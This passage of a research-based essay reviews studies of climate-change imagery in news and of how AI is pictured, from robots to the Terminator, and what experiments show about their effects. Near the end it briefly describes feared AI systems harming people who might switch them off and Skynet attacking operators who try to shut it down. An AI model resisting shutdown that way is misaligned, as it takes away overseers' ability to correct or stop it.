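A share doesn't even mean the user agrees with the picture. Prasse and colleagues found cheerful photographs with hostile captions, including tweets that accused prominent people such as Greta Thunberg or Prince William of hypocrisy. Sharing such a tweet added to the count for a pleasant climate picture while spreading an attack on the person in it. To measure persuasion, a researcher would have to know what viewers would have thought without the picture, and studying three million pictures instead of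 380 doesn't help with that.

### Frozen lakes and rising temperatures

Charts are easier to test than photographs, because a researcher can keep the trend the same and change only what the chart shows. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), an article in Nature Human Behaviour, does this with lakes. It examines why people react so little to slow warming, a reaction it compares to the tale of the frog that stays in a pot while the water heats up. According to the preprint's abstract, the experiments had 799 participants in total.

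In *Informing the Boiling Frog*, researchers describe an experiment in which some participants saw a chart of a town's temperatures and others saw a chart of whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the data so that the trend over time was equally strong in both charts. People who saw the lake chart thought that climate change had affected the town more. They even thought that the temperature had changed more, although their chart showed only ice. The researchers got consistent results with real lake and temperature records.

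A lake chart looks so dramatic partly because gradual warming can greatly change how often a lake freezes. Suppose that winter temperatures in the town vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1°C, and that the lake freezes whenever the winter is colder than a threshold. When the average winter is 1°C below the threshold, the lake freezes in about five winters out of six. After 2°C of warming, the average is 1°C above the threshold, and the lake freezes in about one winter out of six. If the warming takes sixty years, the temperature chart shows a rise of about 0.03°C a year among random variations thirty times as large, while the lake chart shows the lake going from freezing in most winters to freezing in few.

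The two photographs of Muir Glacier work in a similar way, because the ice is there in one and gone in the other. But the lake chart includes every winter in between, so it doesn't depend on which two dates someone chose. The chart leaves out how close each winter came to freezing, which makes the change look more sudden than it was. It can give viewers a more accurate idea of climate change or an exaggerated one, depending on how far they underestimated it before. The main result is about how large the change seemed, and people can think a town's climate has changed a lot without being willing to pay for a heat pump.

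### Tests of what people do

Studies that measure only feelings and intentions can miss a harmful effect. *Wildfire imagery reduces risk information-seeking among homeowners as property wildfire risk increases* gives the clearest example. In this online experiment, some American homeowners saw negative pictures of destruction, such as a burning house, and others saw ordinary landscapes. The negative pictures upset people more but did not change their intentions. However, as the wildfire risk to their property increased, the negative pictures made homeowners less likely to seek information about that risk.

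They also measured whether the homeowners looked for information about their risk. As the wildfire risk to a property increased, the negative pictures made its owner less likely to seek information, so the pictures discouraged the people who needed it most. One explanation, from Rogers's protection motivation theory, is that people who see a danger without a good remedy tend to avoid thinking about it. Yet most of the wildfire professionals the researchers surveyed believed that negative pictures were more engaging.

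Experiments like this are a small part of the research on climate pictures. For their 2026 review, Bravo and colleagues searched two databases for work published between 2005 and 2024, found 845 results, and judged 118 of them relevant. Most of these examine traditional media, and few look at social media or compare different kinds of media. The reviewers also say the field relies heavily on content analysis and on data from a single point in time. Content analysis can show what newspapers print, but not how the pictures affect readers.

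The review's 118 publications don't include all the research on how climate pictures affect people. The review includes only publications in English, which probably accounts for some of the Western bias it reports. Its search also required the word "media" or "news" in the title, keywords or abstract, so it could easily miss an experiment on flood maps or lake charts.

The experiments mostly recruited Americans online. Kingsland devotes a chapter of his dissertation to the bots, inattentive participants and pranksters who get into such surveys. Random answers tend to hide small effects, so some pictures that appeared to have no effect may have had a small one. This doesn't make the effects that were found any larger or longer-lasting.

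A campaigner can reasonably use this evidence to choose a picture of solar panels over one of a smokestack for a leaflet about what people can do, or to put advice next to a picture of a burning house. The evidence is too limited to predict whether the leaflet will change how anyone votes or heats their home. An energy company could test the effect on heating fairly cheaply by sending half its customers a leaflet with a photograph and the other half the same leaflet without one, then comparing the two groups' meter readings over the following year.

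## Have news pictures moved from polar bears to people?

The newspapers that researchers have studied illustrate climate change with many pictures of people and very few of polar bears. This was already true by about 2010, years before Climate Outreach advised campaigners to show human faces, and most of the people pictured then were politicians. In a count of Spanish news pictures from 2023, ordinary people slightly outnumbered politicians, but most pictures of extreme weather showed no people.

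### Politicians came first

For a study published in 2013, O'Neill coded the climate pictures in 13 newspapers, including the Guardian, the Sun, the New York Times and Melbourne's Age. She dates the sample to 2011 in one article and 2010 in another. In her later review, she reports that 48% of the articles had a picture of an identifiable person. Politicians appeared in 28% of the pictures, so they were probably more than half of the people shown. Few pictures showed protests or solutions, according to her 2025 slides.

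She then looked further back, at five British and American newspapers from 2001 to 2009. The usual database didn't reliably show which articles had pictures, so she looked up each article on microfilm. She found almost 5,000 illustrated articles about climate change and coded 1,278 of them.

Until 2004, newspapers often represented climate change with vast, empty landscapes of ice. Pictures of ice made up as much as a quarter of the climate pictures in the Daily Mail and the Daily Telegraph in 2002. From 2005, all five papers used pictures of politicians, and the share of pictures showing climate impacts fell. The share showing solutions rose from almost nothing to 13% by the end of the decade.

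O'Neill describes this as a change of visual frame. The early pictures had a "distancing" frame, which made climate change look far away, while later ones more often had a "contested" frame, which made it look like a dispute among powerful people. The later pictures didn't necessarily make climate change feel closer, since a reader in Norwich may feel as remote from a summit in Copenhagen as from an ice shelf.

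Newspapers therefore turned from ice to people at about the time the polar bear was becoming famous. They did this because climate change had become a political story, with a treaty to ratify and laws to pass, and not to engage readers. Editors illustrated it like any other political story, often with pictures of politicians, which later did badly in the Q-sorts.

The table compares these two counts with the Spanish one.

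| | Britain and US, 2001–2009 | Australia, Britain and US, about 2010 | Spain, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| People | – | 48% | 38% |
| Politicians | 16% | 28% | 11% |
| Climate impacts | 27–41% in the British papers | 23% in Britain, 16% in the US, 7% in Australia | 10% (unusual weather only) |
| Solutions | 9% | Under 7% (energy only) | 8% (renewables and efficiency only) |

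The table can't show that politicians became more common and then less so, because the countries, newspapers and categories all differed between the counts. But solutions made up less than a tenth of the pictures in all three counts.

### Ordinary people in Spanish newspapers

*Photojournalist Framing in the Ecological Crisis* (Fernández-Castrillo and Ramos, 2025) studied a random sample of 606 from 8,021 illustrated articles about climate change published in 2023 on the websites of El País, El Mundo and La Vanguardia. It classified each picture by its main subject. Only four showed polar bears or similar iconic species, and ten showed Arctic landscapes.

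People were the main subject of 233 pictures. Ordinary people appeared in 84 of these, politicians in 68 and scientists in 38. The rest showed business leaders and celebrities. This looks like the change Climate Outreach had asked for.

However, ordinary people's lead over politicians is only 16 pictures, which could easily be luck in a sample of this size, and it depends on how the researchers classified the pictures. They counted a close-up of a minister at a summit as a picture of a politician, but a wide shot of the same summit as a picture of an event. Adding the 19 pictures of political summits to the politicians' total would bring it to 87, three more than for ordinary people. But the researchers counted 27 pictures of protests as events, and most protesters are ordinary people, so a different rule could also widen the lead.

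The newspapers showed 53 of the 84 ordinary people as victims of climate change and 24 as examples of people cutting emissions, adapting or campaigning. Manzo's complaint that climate campaigns treat people in poor countries only as victims also seems to apply to many of the ordinary people in the news. Of the 62 pictures of fires, floods, droughts and other unusual weather, 37 showed no people.

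Fernández-Castrillo and Ramos also studied the first month of coverage of the floods that hit Valencia in October 2024, Spain's worst disaster of the century so far. Even in this coverage, where ordinary people seemed most likely to dominate, politicians were the largest group, with 84 of the 363 pictures in the sample. Victims had 49. Carlos Mazón, the president of the Valencian regional government, appeared in 36. There was good reason to print his photograph, since much of the coverage was about who was to blame for the handling of the crisis, but he still appeared nearly three quarters as often as all the victims together.

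One photograph can show both a problem and a response. About half of the flood pictures showed only the problem and a fifth only a solution, but another fifth showed both. In one of these, volunteers clear debris from a street while an older woman watches from a balcony. It would be well worth repeating the Q-sorts with photographs like this.

American outlets also favour well-known faces. *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (Arnold and Küpfer, 2024) uses 2,853 pictures from the climate pages of eight American outlets. The largest group is portraits of politicians, pundits and other public figures. Some of the pictures have nothing to do with the climate, a common problem when software collects everything on a page.

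Arnold and Küpfer also criticise the way most automated studies count what is in a picture. If a minister stands in the foreground and a family sits on a roof behind him, the usual method counts both equally, though most readers will notice the minister first. They propose weighting each object by its prominence, measured for example by its size, its distance from the centre or its distance from the camera. Researchers could then use the weighted counts to tell whether ordinary people are the subject of a news picture or part of its background.

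### The Guardian's new guidelines

In October 2019 the Guardian announced that it was rethinking its climate pictures, as part of a wider climate pledge. Fiona Shields, its head of photography, had invited the Climate Visuals team to hold a workshop at the paper. More than 20 people came, from the sports desk to the social media staff. Climate Visuals presented its research, criticised the paper's approach, and later sent advice on extreme weather and social media. The Guardian then wrote new photographic guidelines.

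Smith (2019), in *How our Climate Visuals project is helping The Guardian rethink the images*, quotes Shields on why the newspaper was rethinking its pictures. The Guardian was concerned about "how best to depict the climate emergency", and Climate Visuals had told the newspaper that the pictures that define climate change affect how people understand it and act on it. The experiments on opinions and behaviour give this claim only modest support. But a newspaper has to print some picture, so it loses little by choosing one that might work better.

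Smith led the Climate Visuals programme, so he had an interest in presenting the workshop as a success. The policy was probably also a smaller change than it sounds, because polar bears were already rare in the Guardian between 2001 and 2009. Leo Hickman, a former Guardian journalist, told O'Neill in 2018 that the paper avoided them where possible because they had become hackneyed.

The BBC has also deliberately moved away from polar bears, according to Climate Outreach, which nevertheless calls visual clichés "still pervasive". A researcher could measure the effect of the Guardian's guidelines by counting its pictures of polar bears and people for a few years before and after October 2019, then doing the same for a newspaper that made no such change. The second newspaper would help separate the effect of the guidelines from changes in the news itself, such as Greta Thunberg and the school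 strikes, which gave picture editors new faces to print in 2019.

### A library without polar bears

Editors who are advised to avoid polar bears need other pictures to print, so Climate Outreach built its own photo library. weADAPT describes an early version with several hundred captioned pictures in four galleries, for causes, impacts, solutions and "new stories".

Climate Outreach has since added collections on air pollution and the oceans, and another for Wikipedia under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse the pictures under stated conditions. Charities, news organisations and educators can use several of the collections for free. The KR Foundation supported the team's later efforts to work with media and photography organisations other than the Guardian.

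PetaPixel's *Polar Bear Photos Are Losing Their Power as Climate Change Visuals* (2023) reports that the library contains no pictures of polar bears. This is surprisingly strict for a library based on evidence, since a polar bear picture ranked first for willingness to act in Climate Outreach's own survey. But editors can easily find polar bear pictures elsewhere, so the library is probably right to focus on pictures that are harder to find.

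A free library can't replace most news photographs, because it can't supply pictures of a flood that happened yesterday. The Spanish newspapers took 31.5% of their 2023 climate pictures from wire services, and that share rose to 52.3% during the Valencia floods.

The library can compete with stock photographs, the generic pictures that agencies sell for use with any story. These made up only 13% of the Spanish pictures in 2023, but more than half of the pictures of energy and technology, which mostly showed turbines, solar panels and chimneys without people. A photograph of an engineer repairing a turbine would suit the same articles and wouldn't quickly go out of date. If the library has changed news pictures, it has most likely done so in articles about energy.

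### Fun in the sun

Pictures of people can also mislead. In *Visual portrayals of fun in the sun in European news outlets misrepresent heatwave risks* (2022), O'Neill, Hayes and colleagues examined how news websites illustrated the deadly heatwaves of summer 2019. They took five of the most visited sites in each of four countries and kept the 245 articles that linked the heat to climate change. They coded the first picture in each article and judged whether the picture and the text were cheerful.

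Thirty-one percent of the pictures were cheerful, compared with fewer than 1% of the texts. The table shows two of the most common kinds of picture, and one picture could count as both.

| What the picture showed | UK | Netherlands | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People enjoying themselves in or by water | 33% | 27% | 26% | 22% |
| The "idea of heat", such as a thermometer or a blazing sun | 28% | 32% | 45% | 68% |

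Some stories about the dangers of heat ran with pictures of people enjoying it. The French site 20 Minutes illustrated an article about the national heatwave plan with a picture of children in a splash park. The government created the plan after heat killed about 15,000 people in the summer of 2003. The Daily Mail reported that a "vicious" heatwave had killed three swimmers, and showed a smiling young woman leaning back into a fountain. A Dutch site used a picture of people paddling at the beach to illustrate a Red Cross appeal to prepare vulnerable people for the heat.

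These pictures meet several of the usual recommendations. They show real people in ordinary clothes, close to home, and readers can recognise a hot day without a caption. An editor who followed the advice to move from polar bears to local faces could still choose the picture of the woman in the fountain.

The beach pictures mostly leave out the people most at risk from heat, who include older people, people who are already ill and people on low incomes. Young children are also at risk, and they do appear, but playing happily in the water. The pictures that make heat look dangerous mostly show no people, or show them as silhouettes against the sun.

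O'Neill and colleagues cite interviews with chronically ill older people who didn't consider themselves at risk from heat. If people like them see only pictures of swimmers beside heat warnings, they may have little reason to reconsider, though the researchers didn't test this.

The Dutch newspaper Algemeen Dagblad did better. It showed care home residents eating ice cream, a family at home in front of a fan, visibly hot and fed up, and an air-conditioned town hall open to vulnerable people. These scenes were easy to find, so the beach pictures can't be blamed on a lack of alternatives. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the paper may have sent freelance photographers out for specific pictures, as a local and regional outlet might. They suspect that image libraries, the speed of online news and the need for an attractive thumbnail encouraged the beach pictures at other outlets. Earlier research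 on Canadian newspapers suggested that another reason is that an editor often adds the picture after the reporter has finished the text.

All 245 articles appeared before the Guardian published its guidelines, so they don't show whether such policies work. Repeating the study with a more recent heatwave would be a good test.

### Asking a machine for the picture

An editor with no suitable photograph can now generate a picture. O'Neill, White and colleagues (2025), in *How Does GenAI "See" Climate Change*, tested whether this would help. They used five tools to generate pictures on seven topics. The tools were ChatGPT, Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, Microsoft Copilot and Getty Images' generator. The topics were climate change, flooding, heatwaves, migration, net zero, nature and COP26, the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow.

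O'Neill's slides describe the three kinds of prompt. The simple one contained only keywords, such as "climate change". The detailed one added a style, a place and a date, such as "an award-winning newspaper photograph" of flooding in the UK in 2024. The third gave the tool the first five paragraphs of a BBC article on the topic. The researchers concluded that there are "substantial barriers" to making meaningful pictures for climate stories this way, and warned that the tools could reinforce stereotypes.

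That risk arises because the tools learn from large collections of existing pictures, so a vague request will tend to produce whatever people have most often labelled "climate change". In its discussion of AI and climate photography, Climate Outreach gives polar bears clinging to ice as a common example of a cliché. A more specific prompt can avoid this. An editor could ask for an older man in a hot top-floor flat, and current tools would probably draw him well. But she would first have to notice that people like him were missing from the usual pictures, and once she had, she could send a photographer instead.

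The other problem is that a generated flood never happened, and better software won't solve that. A generated picture can illustrate an idea, as a cartoon does, but it can't be evidence that a street in Britain flooded in 2024. Readers who learn that some climate pictures are generated may also start to doubt the real ones. The faked polar bear picture in Science in 2010 showed how useful such doubts are to people who reject climate science.

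### Who is still missing

In December 2025 O'Neill brought much of this research together in a book, *The Visual Life of Climate Change* (O'Neill, 2025). Its publisher describes climate imagery as often "formulaic and narrow in perspective" and remote from many people's lives. The subtitle of the chapter on people, "Politicians and Protesters", fairly summarises whose faces have become familiar. According to the University of Exeter, where she works, she argues in the book that the small set of pictures in regular use excludes many people and places from the discussion about what to do.

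Bravo and colleagues cite the book's finding that communities in the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) remain underrepresented, although some of them suffer the worst effects of climate change. They also note that recent pictures focus increasingly on activists. The faces are more varied than when politicians dominated, but a picture of a marcher in London still doesn't represent a farmer in Malawi whose crop has failed.

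Printing more pictures from poor countries wouldn't solve this. More than half of the Spanish pictures of extreme weather came from abroad, so distant places already appear in the news when disaster strikes. But editors rarely seem to show people there outside of disasters, for example planting trees to ease the heat or arguing with a minister about a sea wall.

The research has a similar gap. In Bravo and colleagues' review, the United States, Britain and Germany account for about 41% of the instances in which a study covered a country, while India accounts for less than 5%. Hardly anyone has counted the pictures in, say, a Dhaka newspaper, which may have been putting its own readers' flooded streets on the front page for thirty years without ever relying on polar bears.

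## Are robots the usual picture of AI, and do they mislead people?

Robots are the usual picture of AI in image searches, but the newspapers that researchers have studied print far more pictures of people. Similarly, the polar bear became the symbol of climate change without ever dominating the news pages. Robot pictures get several things wrong about AI, and critics say they give people false ideas, but there is little evidence that the pictures change opinions by themselves.

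### What an image search finds

A Google Images search for "artificial intelligence" in January 2025 returned human brains, white humanoid robots and a lot of blue. Vrabič Dežman (2025), in *Images of AI*, reproduces the results beside a picture ChatGPT made the same day when asked for an image of artificial intelligence, which shows a humanoid figure with a glowing, transparent brain. AI as Normal Technology's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* describes a similar result from Stable Diffusion. In a test soon after the model's release, over 90% of its pictures of AI contained humanoids.

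A non-profit collaboration called Better Images of AI has run a free library of alternatives since December 2021. Its guide for people who choose or make such pictures, Dihal and Duarte (2023), in *Better Images of AI*, draws on discussions with more than 100 people from technology, the media, education and the arts. The guide lists eight things to avoid:

- the colour blue
- descending code, as in the *Matrix* films
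- the human brain
- references to science fiction
- white robots
- white men in suits
- machines that look human
- versions of Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*, usually with a robot's hand reaching for a human one

Some of these complaints are about stereotypes. For example, Dihal and Duarte argue that white robots link intelligence with white people. Other complaints are about mood. *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (Nadibaidze, 2024) cites Alberto Romele, a philosopher who criticises stock pictures of AI, and his colleague Dario Rodighiero, who suggest that designers may choose blue because it calms viewers and encourages them to accept the technology. Dihal and Duarte make a similar point about blue, but they also warn that pictures of armed androids spread fear. Some stock pictures could soothe people while others scare them, so we can't assume that the whole collection pushes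 opinion in one direction.

### People outnumber robots in the newspapers

Romele and others have complained that robots and science fiction dominate pictures of AI. Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues tested this in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs* (2025). They searched six national German newspapers and magazines, including Der Spiegel and Die Zeit, for illustrated articles with "artificial intelligence" or its German abbreviation in the headline or subtitle. The search covered 2019 and the twelve months from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. They found 589 articles with 818 pictures, and counted the objects in each picture.

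| | 2019 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 150 | 668 |
| Objects in the pictures | 219 | 1,009 |
| Humans, as a share of objects | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Computers | 9% | 13% |
| Humanoids, as a share of robots | 80% | 97% |

These percentages understate how many pictures have a robot, because one picture can contain several objects. They imply about 35 robots in the 150 earlier pictures and 67 in the 668 later ones. If no picture had more than one robot, robots appeared in nearly a quarter of the pictures in 2019 and a tenth of those after ChatGPT. Coverage of AI also grew so much that a regular reader would have seen more robots in the second period, even though their share fell by more than half.

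The humans were mostly people in the story, such as a scientist or a manager, not depictions of AI. Only 37% of the objects in 2019 and 23% in the later period represented AI itself. Robots made up roughly two fifths of these in 2019 and a little under a third later, so they were still a common choice when German editors wanted to show AI.

Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the launch of ChatGPT changed how journalists imagined AI. Someone who has used a chatbot knows that it's a computer program. The launch also gave editors something real to show, and ChatGPT and computer chips became the two most common subjects among the computer pictures.

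The team also concluded that the pictures mostly suited the articles. Robots accompanied only 8% of the later articles on generative AI, which is software that produces text or pictures. The researchers also say that most robots illustrated topics connected with robotics, but their detailed figures for the later period don't support this. Robots appeared about 37 times with generative AI, 20 times with AI in general and three times with reinforcement learning, a training method that the researchers associate with robotics. There were so many articles on generative AI that 8% of them accounted for about half of the robots.

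These were six serious German publications, and the researchers don't claim the result applies elsewhere. They looked at tabloids too, but found few illustrated articles about AI. They recorded only what each picture showed, so they counted friendly and menacing robots the same way.

### Why the counts disagree

Other newspapers seem to follow the German pattern. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues describe a 2019 conference paper by Kong, who found humans in 72% of the AI pictures in the New York Times and 85% of those in China Daily. When the two newspapers pictured AI itself, they usually showed a humanoid robot.

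*The thousand faces of images in AI news* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses pictures from AItopics, a website that gathers news about AI. According to Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, robots were the most common type of picture there and became more common between 2015 and 2019. This may be because the pictures all date from before ChatGPT, or because of the outlets they came from, which Zhai and colleagues don't fully list.

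The method may also have made robots seem more common than they were. Zhai and colleagues used software to sort the pictures into ten groups by appearance, and then interpreted each group themselves. White humanoid robots look much alike, but pictures of people vary more, from a professor at a whiteboard to a chief executive on a stage. The software could therefore put most of the robots in one large group and split the people across several smaller ones, so that robots looked like the most common subject even if there were more pictures of people.

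A simpler reason image searches differ from newspapers is that someone who searches for "artificial intelligence" wants a picture of the idea. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in a year and illustrates 70 with photographs of named people and ten with robots. The photographs of people are labelled with names, such as a minister's or a company founder's, so the search may return the ten robots and none of the people. The results would badly misrepresent the newspaper's pictures, but they would be a good guide to how people picture AI when they have nobody in particular to show.

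Search engines and stock libraries can also keep old pictures in use because, as Vrabič Dežman describes it, they favor familiar ones. An editor in a hurry picks a robot from the first page of results, which helps keep robots there. Image generators learn from the same pictures and add more like them.

Editors know about the problem. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots*, the journalist interviewing the Oxford researcher Maggie Mustaklem admits to having used pictures of eerie robots and blue code because AI is so hard to depict. An article about a new AI law can show a politician, but an article about how chatbots work may have no obvious person to show.

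### AI without a body

Mustaklem compares illustrating an article about language models with a robot to illustrating an article about apples with a photograph of a pear. A language model is software that runs on chips in data centres, and most people see it as text on a screen. The robot picture shows it as something with arms and legs that is in a single place.

Many people pictured AI as robots before ChatGPT. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from the spring of 2020 that asked 1,222 people in the United States to describe AI in one word. Robots or androids were the most common answer, at 36.7%, followed by existing technology, such as computers and speech recognition, at 20.4%. In research cited by *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*, the examples Poles gave most often included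 humanoid robots, advanced computers and self-driving cars.

People who expect a robot may not notice the AI they already use. In Nader and colleagues' survey, 77% of people said that self-driving cars used AI, but only 47% said the same of systems that recommend films or products. Dihal and Duarte worry that people who don't know what AI is can't argue about how companies and governments should use it. For example, a job applicant who imagines AI as an android has little reason to ask whether software rejected her application.

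Neither survey shows that news pictures caused the mistake. Films and novels featured robots long before chatbots existed, and editors may use robots because readers already recognise them. A photograph of a humanoid robot is also the right picture for an article about humanoid robots.

### The robot at the blackboard

In 2023 Dihal and Duarte objected to pictures of robots deep in thought or solving hard mathematics problems on a blackboard. They said the pictures exaggerated what AI could do and encouraged unrealistic fears and expectations of human-like intelligence arriving soon. They added that AI and human brains have little in common and that "AI technologies are highly specialised".

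The part about ability is now out of date. AI models have since proved results that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. The leading models aren't highly specialised either, since the same model can write software, summarise a contract and work on a theorem. A picture of a robot puzzling over an equation on a blackboard now probably understates what AI can do in mathematics.

Pictures of robots are still wrong to give AI a body, because even a model that proves a theorem is software and needs no robot. Critics often object both to showing AI with a body and to showing it as a thinker, but the first objection has held up much better.

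The guide's first principle is honesty, which it defines as showing what a system can do "and nothing more". An editor who followed this rule in 2023 would have chosen pictures that were too modest by 2026. The rule also makes it hard to warn with pictures about *catastrophic AI risk*, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, because the danger hasn't happened yet. Greenpeace had the same trouble when it tried to warn people with photographs. The rule works well for an article about a hospital's new scanning software, but it would rule out almost any picture of a future danger, however likely.

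### Does the danger come from malice?

A robot with red eyes and a gun looks as if it hates people. But researchers who worry about catastrophic AI risk mostly fear that a very capable system might pursue a goal its makers didn't intend. Such a system might harm people because they were in the way or might switch it off, and it wouldn't need to feel anything about them to do so.

After watching clips from *Terminator 2*, one member of Nader and colleagues' focus groups thought that an AI disaster was realistic but would look nothing like the films. The participant thought a system that was "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another" might accidentally destroy the world while trying to optimise some product.

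The plot of *Terminator 2* is a little closer to this worry than the pictures from it are. The computer system Skynet attacks humanity after its operators panic and try to shut it down, so it has a reason beyond cruelty. A still of a metal skull doesn't show this reason. The film is relevant to an article about AI systems resisting shutdown, but readers who haven't seen it will see only a monster in the still.

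Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's intervention, are a different case because they have bodies and people design them to kill, but they don't look like Terminators. Nadibaidze points out that military AI also includes software that analyses data or helps officers make decisions, and that armed forces mostly plan to combine people with machines rather than replace soldiers with conscious robots. Some news outlets print a humanoid killer robot with a caption explaining that killer robots don't look like this. The caption at least corrects the picture, unlike the one National Geographic added to the starving bear, but using a photograph of a drone would be simpler.

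### Where are the makers?

Dihal and Duarte argue that pictures of a robot standing alone hide the people responsible for AI and make it look as if it acts of its own free will. Nadibaidze says that pictures of robots turning on their creators likewise draw attention away from the people who decide to develop and use the weapons, because they make an uprising look inevitable. Born similarly observed that polar bear pictures show no trace of the industries behind the emissions.

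This criticism seems right, but newspapers avoid much of the problem by printing so many pictures of people, including many who study, build or sell AI. Scientists were about a fifth of the people whose professions the German researchers could identify, and managers were another common group.

The guide's advice makes it harder to show who is responsible. It tells editors to avoid pictures of white men in suits, on the grounds that they reinforce stereotypes and leave out the data labellers and miners whose work AI depends on. But a few of the people who decide when to release a powerful model are white men in suits. In an article about such a decision, a photograph of the person who made it is more useful than one of a data labeller, who had no say in it.

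AI agents now carry out long tasks without anyone approving each step. It is therefore no longer safe to say in general that a person is always involved in what an AI system does, or that "the human is always in the loop", as a journalism professor put it at one of the guide's discussions. A picture of someone supervising every action could mislead readers as much as a picture of a robot acting alone, although the company that trained an agent and the person who set it to work are still responsible for it.

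### A danger from the cinema

Robot pictures might also make a real danger look fictional. Nadibaidze reports that Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, considers references to *The Terminator* inappropriate. He thinks they suggest that such weapons belong to the future, when countries are already developing and using them.

A participant in *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a focus group study about AI in medicine, first came across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, which suggested to them that AI "is a fantasy world". This is the reaction Russell worries about, though one person's recollection can't show how common it is.

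Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had nearly the opposite concern. They thought that stories about superintelligence and human extinction, though important, could distract the public from more pressing issues. One pointed out that the greatest risk doesn't necessarily lie in the stories that are vivid and easy to talk about. Science fiction could both make people take a danger less seriously, as Russell thinks, and make them give it too much attention, as these experts think, since people can talk about something a great deal without believing in it.

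### An experiment with the Terminator

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested whether pictures like these change what people think of AI. They ran an experiment in a nationally representative online survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone first read a short definition of AI, which mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves". Each person then got one of four texts and one of four sets of pictures, chosen at random.

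| Text | Pictures |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many problems | An Amazon Echo Dot speaker and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri |
| AI brings dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity" | Two real personal robots, roughly human in shape |
| Both of these statements | A Terminator robot with the Skynet logo, and the robot villain Ultron from an *Avengers* film |

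People then said how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the answers on the ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 (least support for AI) to 4 (most).

The pictures alone had no significant effect. Between 453 and 548 people saw each set, enough for a good chance of detecting an average difference of about a fifth of a point. Pictures of the Terminator and Ultron therefore probably don't reduce average support for AI by much, if at all.

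The texts had a small effect on support for AI. People who read only the hopeful text averaged 2.59, and people who read only the frightening one, which included a sentence about the end of humanity, averaged 2.41. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no text, who averaged 2.50.

The effect of a picture depended on the text beside it, as some accounts say it did for Hart and Feldman's pictures of solar panels. Support was highest (2.70) among people who got the hopeful text with the Echo Dot and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who got the frightening text with the film robots. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who knew little about AI couldn't tell what the pictures implied until a matching text gave them a clue.

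The gap of 0.48 points doesn't isolate the effect of the Terminator, because the two groups saw different texts as well as different pictures. They were also the highest and lowest of 16 groups, each with about 120 people. Even if neither texts nor pictures had any effect, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest groups. The researchers' theory would predict which groups came highest and lowest, so chance is less likely to explain the whole gap. But the real effect of choosing the most hostile combination over the most favourable one is probably smaller than 0.48 points.

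The study has other limits. Each person saw the pictures once, briefly, after years of seeing films and news. The survey also took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released, when many people had less experience of AI to compare with a picture. A picture of the Terminator might have less effect today on someone who uses a chatbot regularly, or more effect on someone who has begun to worry about how chatbots will develop.

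### Words, avatars and killer robots

Most of the other relevant experiments changed words instead of pictures. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe one in Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and varied whether the questions called them "killer robots". They also asked which science fiction films and series people had seen, putting these questions first for half the sample and last for the rest. If memories of *The Terminator* make people afraid of such weapons, the people asked about films first should have opposed the weapons more.

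Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they answered the film questions first. This order effect appeared only among the keenest fans, who must have been a small part of each half of the sample, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Young and Carpenter also refer to the effects of killer robot "images", but the experiment didn't show participants any.

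Carpenter had found the same in an earlier survey. Support for a campaign against autonomous weapons didn't change when she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" instead of describing it neutrally. She concluded that people fear killer robots because an armed machine that chooses its own targets is frightening, whatever it's called. She did think the name affected media coverage. A dramatic name may therefore bring a campaign attention without changing people's opinions, much as frightening climate pictures attract attention without getting people personally involved.

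*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two newer experiments, run in Germany in August 2025, when chatbots were already familiar. The first varied only the text. In it, 862 people read an article about a medical chatbot, described either in human terms, such as warmth, or in mechanical ones, such as precision. The mechanical wording increased trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale in articles that stressed risks, but made practically no difference in articles that stressed progress.

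The second experiment did include a picture. Its 868 participants talked either to "Kai", a chatbot with a human avatar and a warm manner, or to "InfoBot", which had a computer chip as its icon and kept to the facts. People felt more of a personal connection with Kai, but there was no reliable difference in trust. The two chatbots differed in picture, name and style, so the avatar's effect can't be separated from the others. The avatar also represented a chatbot that people were using, which is very different from a picture of a robot above a news article.

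This leaves Bingaman and colleagues' study as the best available test of robot pictures. Researchers know relatively little about whether stories about AI influence the public at all, according to *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode et al., 2024), and they know even less about whether pictures do.

### Do people believe the films?

Nader and colleagues found no significant link between getting information about AI from entertainment and believing that AI could take over the world.

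Nader and colleagues did report that people who thought screen AI was realistic were 1.3 times more likely to believe AI could take over the world. Of the 455 people who found screen AI realistic, 108 (24%) believed this, compared with 33 (19%) of the 175 who found it unrealistic. These counts are weak evidence of a link, because a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even if the two beliefs were unrelated. The paper gives a much smaller probability, 0.005, perhaps because its test also included people with no view on the films.

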